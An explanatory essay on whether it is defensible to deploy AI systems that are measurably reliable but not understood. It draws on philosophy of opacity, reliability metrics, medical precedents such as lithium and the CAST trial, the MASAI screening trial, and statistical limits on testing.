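# Is it ever defensible to deploy AI that works reliably but is not understood? The case for use, the case for caution, and the appeal to "the right side of history"

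## What does it mean to rely on a system without understanding it?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems have measured error rates, but nobody can explain in detail how they produce their results. Engineers build most of these systems with machine learning. They let a program adjust millions or billions of numbers until its answers on a large set of examples are right, instead of writing the rules that turn an input into an output themselves. Philosophers of science, engineers and ethicists all debate whether it is acceptable to use such a system before anyone understands it. They often misunderstand one another because "reliable" and "understood" each have several meanings.

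Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people for cancer with a program that reads their scans, and 600 of them have the disease. The program finds 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. So it finds 540 cancers, misses 60, and raises 4,970 false alarms among the 99,400 people who are well. The program's makers know these figures, but they do not know its mechanism, the internal process that turns an input (a scan) into an output (a verdict). The health service is the deployer, the body that decides to use the program, and deployment begins when the verdicts start to affect people outside a test.

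### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers call such a program opaque. Most of them start from a definition Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when he was writing about computer simulations in physics and biology. He called a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys did not explain that phrase, but Zednik (2019) did when he applied the definition to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. For Zednik, an element is a step from input to output, or a momentary state of the system. It is epistemically relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another step or the output.

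On this account, opacity is a particular person's lack of knowledge. A system is opaque to someone who cannot follow or explain its steps from input to output, but it may be clear enough to someone else. Zednik gives the example of a program that scores loan applicants. The bank teller has to know in which format to enter a date of birth, the employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk, and a regulator has to find out whether the program marks people down for having been born abroad. Only the engineer needs to know the variables inside. Zednik argues that for several of the others, making the program transparent means identifying the features of the world that it tracks. Similarly, a doctor who learns that the scan reader responds to small dense lumps has learned something useful without seeing its code.

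In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which are secrecy by a company or state, a reader's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the model itself. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) draws on her list and mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. The health service may face all three sources of opacity at once, but they need different remedies. A contract can end the secrecy and a course can supply the training, but neither helps the engineers, who already have full access and training and still cannot explain what the model's numbers do together.

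The opacity of scale makes the problem hard, and there is some dispute about how to describe it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts always attribute opacity to the limits of the person, when some of it has another origin. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) emphasizes speed, since neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Speed seems the wrong test because, as Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and anyone can examine it afterwards. An engineer who examines the scan reader's run afterwards finds a complete record of a vast number of multiplications, but no reason that a doctor could use.

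Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other, and partly to themselves. A radiologist who says a shadow "looks wrong" may be unable to say much more.

### What there is to understand

Someone who complains that nobody understands the scan reader could mean that nobody knows how it was built, how it works in general, or why it flagged one particular scan. It is possible to know one of these without knowing the others.

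The makers know a good deal about how the system was built, because they chose the type of network, the learning procedure and the scans it learned from. But training set the values of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the makers may be unable to explain why it settled on those values.

Engineers know less about how the system works in general, even though they can usually read off every parameter. Zednik gives two reasons. The parameters interact in ways that make their joint effect almost impossible to trace, and networks form higher-level representations that do not map neatly onto single parameters. An engineer could know the value of every parameter and still not know whether the program responds to the edge of a lump or to its texture.

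A single verdict is sometimes easier to explain than the whole system. One technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network from the output, scores each pixel by how much it contributed, and displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. If the bright patch coincides with a visible lump, the doctor has some explanation of why the scan was flagged. But Zednik adds that the map helps only when the highlighted pixels resemble something a person can recognise, and machine learning is known for picking up patterns that people cannot. Even many heatmaps do not amount to a general rule for how the system reaches its verdicts.

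Creel instead distinguishes between knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. Knowing more about one doesn't necessarily mean knowing more about the others. For example, a corrupted scan file can cause a program to raise a false alarm even if its makers understand the algorithm perfectly.

All this makes "full understanding" a poor standard. Taken literally, Humphreys's definition counts a system as opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element of it, and hardly any large program would count as transparent. (Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that in another respect the definition is too narrow, even for simulations.) Climate models are a typical example. Modellers join separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, then add local fixes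 that make the whole thing run but have no basis in theory. They may understand one of the parts well and still not know which features account for the success of the whole. In 2004 Humphreys concluded that where this kind of opacity can't be eliminated, science has to stop insisting on transparency. Creel thinks that conclusion is premature and recommends looking for whatever partial transparency the task calls for, since even a partial view helps people explain results and spot faults.

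What a person can know about a system can also change. Humphreys did allow for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot possibly know, but Zednik reads him as referring to practical limits, set by the person's time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make more of a system knowable. Understanding thus comes in degrees, and it is useful to ask who knows which elements of the scan reader, and whether they know enough for what they have to do.

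### What a reliability figure has to contain

Reliability is how often a system gives a correct or acceptable output under stated conditions. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is under revision, according to NIST's *Measure*. It uses a similar definition, taken from a 2022 international standard: the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Under both definitions, reliability depends on the conditions specified. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the users, inputs and circumstances it covers, and documented evidence. It also argues that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not measure reliability.

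The scan reader shows why a single average is no use. It gives the right verdict on 540 people with cancer and 94,430 without, so it is about 95% accurate. A program that always answered "no cancer" would be 99.4% accurate but miss everyone who has cancer.

Characterised reliability is reliability that someone has measured, with its uncertainty, for a stated kind of input, setting and period. For the scan reader, a statement of it might run as follows: "On screening scans of adults aged 50 to 70 without symptoms, taken on two makes of scanner at four hospitals during 2025, the program found 90% of the cancers that doctors confirmed within a year (95% interval: 87% to 92%) and flagged 5% of the people without cancer (4.9% to 5.1%)." Each part of that sentence blocks a misreading:

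- **The kind of case.** The figures say little about patients who already have symptoms, or about thirty-year-olds.
- **The setting.** A fifth hospital may own another scanner, or have staff who position patients differently.
- **The period.** Pan and colleagues insist that evidence expires: when anyone changes the model, the data it draws on or the software around it, the affected parts need testing again.
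- **The types of error.** A missed cancer and a false alarm do different harm to different people, and the ratio between them (60 to 4,970) vanishes in an average.
- **The uncertainty.** The interval of 87% to 92% assumes that the test included 600 cancers. Had it included only 60, the same 90% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 95%, which for the 600 people with cancer means between 30 and 120 missed.

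Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard for systems that write out their reasoning, counting a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. There are good engineering reasons for this, but it includes part of how the system works in the definition of "reliable". To ask whether reliability can substitute for understanding, we have to define the two separately, or the definition will already answer part of the question.

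### Calibration and robustness

A program can be reliable in this sense and still misstate its own certainty. Calibration is the match between the confidence that a system attaches to its outputs and the rate at which they turn out correct. In the words of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, "80% confidence should yield 80% success". To measure it, a tester sorts the N cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence c and the observed success rate y, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number n of cases in the bin:

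calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |y − c|

Suppose the scan reader labels every flag "99% certain". It has flagged 5,510 people, of whom 540 have cancer, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. The detection rate is still 90%, but a doctor who believed the label would be badly misled. Conversely, a program that gave everyone a 0.6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated, since 600 in 100,000 people have it. But the program would be useless because it lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher scores to people who are ill.

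Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the hospital starts compressing its image files and the detection rate drops from 90% to 72%, the same ratio, applied to detection rates, is 0.8. The 90% figure was correct for the uncompressed files. This is a mild instance of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system is tested on and the cases it is used on.

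The error rate also does not show whether a system fails on the same cases every time, which affects what the health service can do about the 60 missed cancers. Rabanser and colleagues call this property consistency. They run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and score the task (2p − 1)², so that always succeeding and always failing both score 1 and succeeding half the time scores 0. A scan reader that misses the same 60 tumours on every reading scores 1, and reading the scans again would catch none of them. A reader that misses any given tumour one time in ten, at random, scores 0.64, and a second reading would catch about 54 of the 60 but produce more false alarms.

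Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for a family of properties that includes calibration and robustness. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in accuracy came with only small gains in the other properties. It is therefore risky to infer one of these properties from another, and a deployer who wants to know about calibration or robustness has to measure them.

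### The two claims

The case for use holds that measured reliability can be enough. If the health service knows its figures of 540, 60 and 4,970 for its own patients and scanners, it knows enough to decide, and an account of the mechanism would be welcome but not required. Philosophers of science defend a related claim called computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy ones most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder defend this view for images of black holes, which nobody can check by travelling to the object. They argue that astronomers can establish a program's reliability without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods give independent checks on its results. The claim about deployment is broader, because the health service acts on the program's verdicts, and those actions affect people who did not choose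 the program.

The claim on the side of caution is that later generations will condemn those who did not wait for understanding. Someone who made this claim against the health service would say that later generations will be dismayed that hospitals let a machine nobody could explain decide who was told they might have cancer, and that the service should wait so as to be on "the right side of history". The argument needs two premises: that later generations will in fact disapprove, and that their disapproval gives people today a reason to wait. Neither premise is about the error rate, so the argument would be unchanged if the makers cut the false alarms from 4,970 to 500.

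## Does medicine show that reliable results are enough?

Doctors have often prescribed drugs long before anyone knew how the drugs worked, and defenders of opaque AI treat this as a precedent. If a health service may give patients a pill because trials show that it helps, then perhaps it may use the scan reader because tests show how often it is right. The philosopher Alex John London put forward the best-known version of this argument in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

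1. Medicine is right to use some treatments even though nobody knows their mechanism.
2. What justifies these treatments is that researchers have carefully tested their effects.
3. Researchers can test the effects of an opaque AI system in the same way.
4. Drugs and AI systems do not differ in any way that would make testing enough for one and too little for the other.
5. So tested effects can justify the use of an opaque AI system.

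Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. The first two are easier to defend, though the second needs more care than it first appears to.

### Aspirin, lithium and the law

London's main examples are aspirin and lithium. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, and doctors gave it for pain and fever for 72 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that play a part in pain and inflammation. That is somewhat less than the "nearly a century" London gives. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1970. Researchers still have no settled account of how it steadies mood.

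US law fits the first two premises well. To sell a new drug, a company has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and, since 1962, has also had to provide "substantial evidence" that it is effective, which means evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies in patients. The company does not have to explain how the drug works. Under the labelling rules, the label summarises what researchers have established about the mechanism or states that the mechanism is unknown.

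A lawful rule can still be a bad one, but the alternative, requiring an explanation first, looks much worse here. Anyone who followed it would still be withholding lithium 77 years after Cade's report.

London accepts that explanations are useful in fields that have good ones, such as structural engineering. An engineer who knows the loads, materials and stresses can calculate whether a bridge will stand and explain each choice to the people paying for it. Medicine is different, he argues, because so many of the body's causal mechanisms are still unknown. He takes the point from Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with only theory.

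The argument from medicine applies where theory is poor, so it is narrower than its users sometimes suggest. An engineer could not use the history of aspirin to justify building a bridge without calculations on the grounds that the last ten had stood.

### Plausible mechanisms can mislead

The other half of London's argument is that believing in a mechanism can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Another theory, about how cancer drugs act, led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, and that theory failed too. Most drugs that fail in development also had a respectable theory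 behind them. London adds that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there.

A trial of heart drugs shows the danger more clearly than these examples. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors were trying to prevent sudden death in people who had survived a heart attack. They knew that survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they knew of a mechanism that could explain why: an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s on evidence that they suppressed abnormal rhythms. According to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed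 drugs of this class without verified evidence that they reduced the risk of sudden death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) looked for that evidence. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly, to find out whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Only patients who responded went on to the randomised stage, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who a placebo.

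The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. After an average of ten months, as Journal Watch (1991) reported from the final analysis, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The deaths divide up like this:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
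| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, gives higher ratios, with a 3.6-fold risk of death from arrhythmia and a 2.5-fold risk from any cause. The final counts give ratios of about 2.6 and 2.4, and the higher ones seem to come from the preliminary 1989 report. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

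Philosophers of medicine usually take this episode to show that statistical evidence should rank above evidence about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* takes that reading from Jeremy Howick and contrasts it with Bennett Holman's. Holman thinks the episode is mainly a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which drug companies' financial interests shaped the evidence, and that it gives no sufficient reason for that ranking.

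Holman may be right about that, but CAST creates a problem for London's second premise on either reading. Tests had shown that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but nobody had tested whether they kept people alive. A treatment is therefore justified by a tested effect on the outcome that matters, and tests of AI systems often measure an intermediate result instead. The scan reader's 90% detection rate has the same weakness as a count of suppressed beats, because it shows a benefit only if finding those cancers leads to longer or better lives.

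### An AI system tested like a treatment

Beyond a good score on stored images, London wants developers to compare a system with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and to measure outcomes that matter clinically. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, comes close to this standard.

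Between April 2021 and December 2022, her team randomly assigned almost 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram scoring 9 or less, and two read each one scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

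Radiologists using the program found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 in the control group. False-alarm rates were nearly the same (1.5% with the program and 1.4% in the control group), and the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is not always better, because some of the additional ones might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would do harm. The team had therefore planned from the start to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening. *The Lancet* published the count in January 2026. There were 82 in the AI-supported group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). When these are added to the cancers found at screening, the AI-supported procedure caught 80.5% of the total (338 of 420) and the standard procedure 73.8% (262 of 355).

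The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the drop from 93 to 82 could easily be chance. The trial does show that the AI-supported procedure is unlikely to miss many more cancers than two radiologists do. The team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is just within that limit. It is not yet known whether fewer women die.

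MASAI is good evidence for London's third premise. Lång's team could measure what happened to women when radiologists used the program without explaining how it arrived at its scores. But the team tested the program and the radiologists together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. A health service that let the program judge mammograms on its own could not rely on these results.

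### Drugs stay the same and software does not

A lithium tablet sold this year contains the same active ingredient as one sold in 1970, but the maker of an AI system that reads medical scans may change it every few months. The trial results then apply to a version no longer in use.

The obvious reply is to control the changes. A hospital can insist on keeping the version tested in the trial, or the maker can test each new version before release. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) report in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* that the British regulator may ask the maker for a "predetermined change control plan" setting out its intended changes in advance. London himself wants hospitals to audit a system regularly as clinical conditions change. He also points out that doctors routinely give drugs to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials, so even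 an unchanged drug may not have the same effect.

I think this reply works in principle, but it requires a long wait. The MASAI team published its interval cancer count about three years after enrolling the last woman, and few software makers will wait that long between versions. In practice, regulators will have to accept quicker and weaker tests for most updates, and the analogy with drugs will weaken accordingly.

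### Doctors who cannot explain

Another answer to London is that a doctor who prescribes lithium understands more than he acknowledges. She doesn't know how lithium acts on the brain, but she knows that her patient has unstable moods, roughly what kinds of people took part in the trials, and how often the treatment succeeded. So she can tell the patient which facts led her to recommend it, and that she would have recommended something else if he had been much older than anyone in the trials. If an opaque system picks the treatment, she can't tell him which facts about him led to that choice.

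A doctor's explanations matter for care as well as for courtesy. A patient who doubts an upsetting diagnosis may accept it and start treatment once a doctor has explained it. Patients with side effects are more likely to continue treatment if the doctor has answered their questions, and those choosing between treatments need to know why each is being offered.

On this view, doctors should use opaque systems in only two situations. One is when a patient is so ill that there is little to lose. The other is when the system acts as a "co-pilot", suggesting something the doctor had missed and can then confirm for herself.

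Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, reply that doctors can often justify advice without knowing how a machine produced it. They imagine a system that estimates that a middle-aged woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. Her doctor cannot say how the system reached these conclusions, but he can point to her jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing, and explain why the advice makes medical sense. The patient can then weigh it against her own priorities. They add that nobody expects doctors to explain the technology of an MRI machine.

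One difficulty is that the doctor's reasons may have nothing to do with the system's. Programs that generate explanations for opaque models face the same worry, and *Justifiability and AI*, by Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, records the criticism that these programs merely rationalise after the fact. But a doctor who says "these symptoms support the diagnosis" is making a claim about the patient, which can be true even if she knows nothing about the program. She would mislead the patient only if she presented her reasons as the program's.

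The lithium comparison has a weakness, though, because lithium is a treatment and the scan reader judges who needs one. London can answer that medicine also relies on diagnostic tests and on the hunches of experienced doctors. That reply is fair for a screening program. When the scan reader flags a woman, other doctors can take more images and a tissue sample, so an independent check follows almost automatically. There is no such check when it clears her. Under the co-pilot rule, then, the health service should worry most about the 60 people whose cancers the program misses, because no doctor looks at their scans to confirm the result, whereas in MASAI a radiologist did.

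### Would a less accurate tool help patients more?

London sharply criticizes people who would choose an interpretable system over a more accurate opaque one. Without concrete assurance of some compensating benefit, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." If the scan reader finds 540 of the 600 cancers and a simpler program finds 510, choosing the simpler one means missing 30 more cancers.

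Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that this counts what the program finds, when the outcome for patients is what matters. Doctors decide whether to act on the program's advice, and they may ignore advice they can't make sense of. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the task, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who perceive the system as opaque. Even if this aversion is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build something doctors will use.

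The simpler program could lead to more people being treated, even though it correctly flags fewer cancers. As a made-up example, suppose doctors act on 80% of the opaque program's correct flags and 95% of the simpler program's, and that the cancers they dismiss go untreated. The opaque program then leads to treatment for 432 people (80% of 540), and the simpler one for about 485 (95% of 510).

Hatherley and colleagues add that some doctors do not want maximum accuracy. In interviews, some pathologists said they only wanted a tool to point them to suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may also be smaller than London assumes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, especially on data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure.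 She would keep opaque systems out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model does as well.

The standard example in favour of interpretability is Rich Caruana and colleagues' study of a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The network rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A doctor who used the score to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose scoring of asthma they could see and correct.

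London replies that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under the usual care. It would be a mistake to use it for a different question, and he would prevent this by limiting each system to the task it was tested on. He also worries that a readable model invites the mistake it is supposed to prevent, because people take its associations for causes. I find this convincing but incomplete, because someone still has to notice that the question has changed, and that is easier with a readable model.

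I think more of London's position survives the objection from Hatherley and colleagues than they suggest. They accuse him of assuming that accuracy leads to better health, but he asks for trials that compare systems with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. If doctors ignored the opaque program, such a trial would show it. The objection therefore applies to a hospital that buys whichever program has the best test score, but not to one that waits for a trial like MASAI. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems, and they accept that these may bring substantial benefits. They reject a blanket priority for accuracy, and London's remark was also about a blanket preference.

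### Accuracy and what else?

Recent writers have mostly stopped defending either blanket rule, and ask instead what has to accompany accuracy. Allen and colleagues would let the amount of oversight depend on risk. They score a possible harm by multiplying its probability, its severity and the uncertainty about both, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. Halving our confidence in an estimate therefore doubles the score. A low-risk system may go into standard use with routine monitoring, while a high-risk one counts as experimental and needs ethics approval, rigorous clinical evidence and close human supervision. (Taken literally, they score benefits with the same three factors, so that a benefit also counts for more the less sure we are of it. That seems backwards.)

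Prince and Savulescu are responding to rules much stricter than the FDA's rules for drugs without a known mechanism. They report that the Australian regulator considers black-box AI insufficiently transparent and will not approve it for healthcare. They argue that an opaque system must be at least as accurate as doctors and will usually need something else in its favour. In a January 2026 summary on the blog of the journal *Big Data & Society*, they wrote that a highly accurate and reliable system is permissible if further conditions hold, such as patient consent and regulatory oversight, and that urgency can strengthen the case.

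The original article requires accuracy and "at least one other factor", so consent, urgency and oversight need not all be present. Some of these factors can conflict. In an emergency, doctors may treat people who are unable to consent, so urgency partly replaces consent. The kind of decision also matters. Prince and Savulescu are wary of letting an opaque system rank patients for liver transplants, however well it predicts survival, because the ranking also depends on what is fair.

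Consent also lets patients choose the less effective option. In another of their cases, a woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system suggests a treatment that works for 70% of patients, and her doctor suggests one that works for 50% but comes with an explanation. After so long without answers, she might reasonably want either, so the doctor offers her both.

The demand for accuracy is harder to apply where there are no doctors to compare with. Prince and Savulescu would accept "sufficiently accurate" systems for people in remote areas who would otherwise get no care, provided that a doctor can review the decision if the patient asks. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a system must match doctors. A better standard would be that the system must beat whatever care the patient would otherwise receive.

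Urgency doesn't justify using the health service's scan reader, since almost everyone it screens is well and can wait a week for a radiologist. The case for using it would have to rest on oversight by radiologists who look at the scans, and on consent, through an invitation letter that tells people a program will also read their scans.

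## How much testing would justify trust in the results?

Computational reliabilism, which Doboszewski and Elder defend for images of black holes, adapts an older theory called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain that process. People can be justified in trusting their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

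Durán and Jongsma doubt that looking inside a program would settle whether to believe it. Suppose engineers build a second program that displays what the scan reader responds to. A radiologist now has to trust the second program, which may be as opaque as the first. (They still count transparency among the signs of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to square with their claim that the theory doesn't require it.)

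### A propensity and its evidence

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, which is not quite the same as a good track record.

A program can build a perfect record by luck without being reliable. One that reads scans by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. If a thousand companies sold such programs, probably at least one would get its first ten scans right, but there would be no reason to trust its eleventh reading, which would still be a coin toss. A track record is evidence of how likely a program is to be right, and a longer record is stronger evidence.

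Durán also counts other things as evidence, and he sorts these "reliability indicators" into three types. The first is technical performance, which covers error rates, data handling, and validation (comparing outputs with independent data). The second is the program's connection to scientific practice, including the knowledge of the experts who helped build it. The third is social, and covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities. The earlier version of the theory had four indicators: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

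Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photos and reported a score of 0.954, which is the chance that the program ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. Durán reads this loosely as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that anyone should believe its results, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes.

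This makes the theory both more demanding and vaguer than it first appears. Durán admits he has no complete account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. He also accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its cancer treatment recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

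The phrase "most of the time" can also be misleading, because the scan reader is right about most people but wrong about most of those it flags. A doctor can reasonably conclude that a flagged person has roughly a 10% chance of cancer, which is enough to justify more tests.

Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups trust the algorithm and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient for a justified medical decision, since someone still has to weigh the risks and ask what the patient wants.

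### When an expert disagrees

Suppose the scan reader flags a scan that an experienced radiologist considers normal. She can't ask the program for its reasons, and it is unclear how much its verdict should change her mind. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem and credits it to a 2020 paper by Krishnan.

Computational reliabilism seems to have a simple answer, which is to defer to the doctor or the program, whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that this helps only where someone has shown which one is. He thinks such cases are rare, and says that claims of superhuman accuracy have usually proved exaggerated or misleading under closer scrutiny. The program may also do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in one community or for one disease.

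In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) offers one possible reply, comparing trust in opaque AI to a layperson's trust in a specialist. People reasonably evacuate their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, even though they can't check the forecast themselves. The comparison fits the patient well, but it fits the radiologist less well because she is a specialist herself and has her own reading of the same scan.

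A better reply is that she needs to know what happens when they disagree, not which of them is more reliable overall. If the hospital follows up 1,000 people whom the program flagged and radiologists cleared, and 20 turn out to have cancer, a person in that position has about a 2% chance of cancer. The hospital can decide whether 2% justifies another scan without ranking the doctor and the program. The MASAI trial similarly avoided the ranking by testing radiologists and the program together.

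This makes much of the reconciliation problem testable, but only if somebody collects the data. Hatherley's point about groups also applies, because 2% may be the average of 0.5% in one group and 10% in another.

### The rule of three

Testing often ends without a single failure, but the system may still fail later. A short calculation shows how much confidence a clean test record justifies.

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be just barely believable, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time:

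(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose the health service wants to be sure that its software never attaches one patient's verdict to another patient's file. It runs 3,000 test cases and finds no mix-ups. The upper bound on the mix-up rate is then 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, because a clean run would be unlikely if the true rate were higher. But the test can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 100 mix-ups among the 100,000 people the service screens.

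One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. So if the service had found one mix-up in its 3,000 cases, it could only say the rate is probably below one in 630.

The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, that someone would notice a failure, and that nobody changes the system in the meantime. Independence is a strong assumption for software because every copy of a program has the same faults, and a bad update can make all the copies fail in the same week.

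### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far safer than this. Aviation regulators require a failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing could measure failure rates this low in software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year from a different calculation. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is about an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing.

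Running many copies at once shortens the wait. A thousand copies would need 340 years, and 100,000 copies would need about three and a half years. But few products have 100,000 copies running before they go on sale, so most of this testing would be done on the public.

Another way to shorten the testing is to combine programs. If two programs each fail once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each program in about 11 years, or in one year with 11 copies. But it is hard to show that the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written by separate programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that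 measuring how often two versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. Two scan-reading programs trained on similar scans may well miss the same tumours.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars fall between the scan reader and the airliner. Human drivers kill enough people to make the roads dangerous, but so few per mile that it is hard to show in a test that a driverless car does better. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate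 the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

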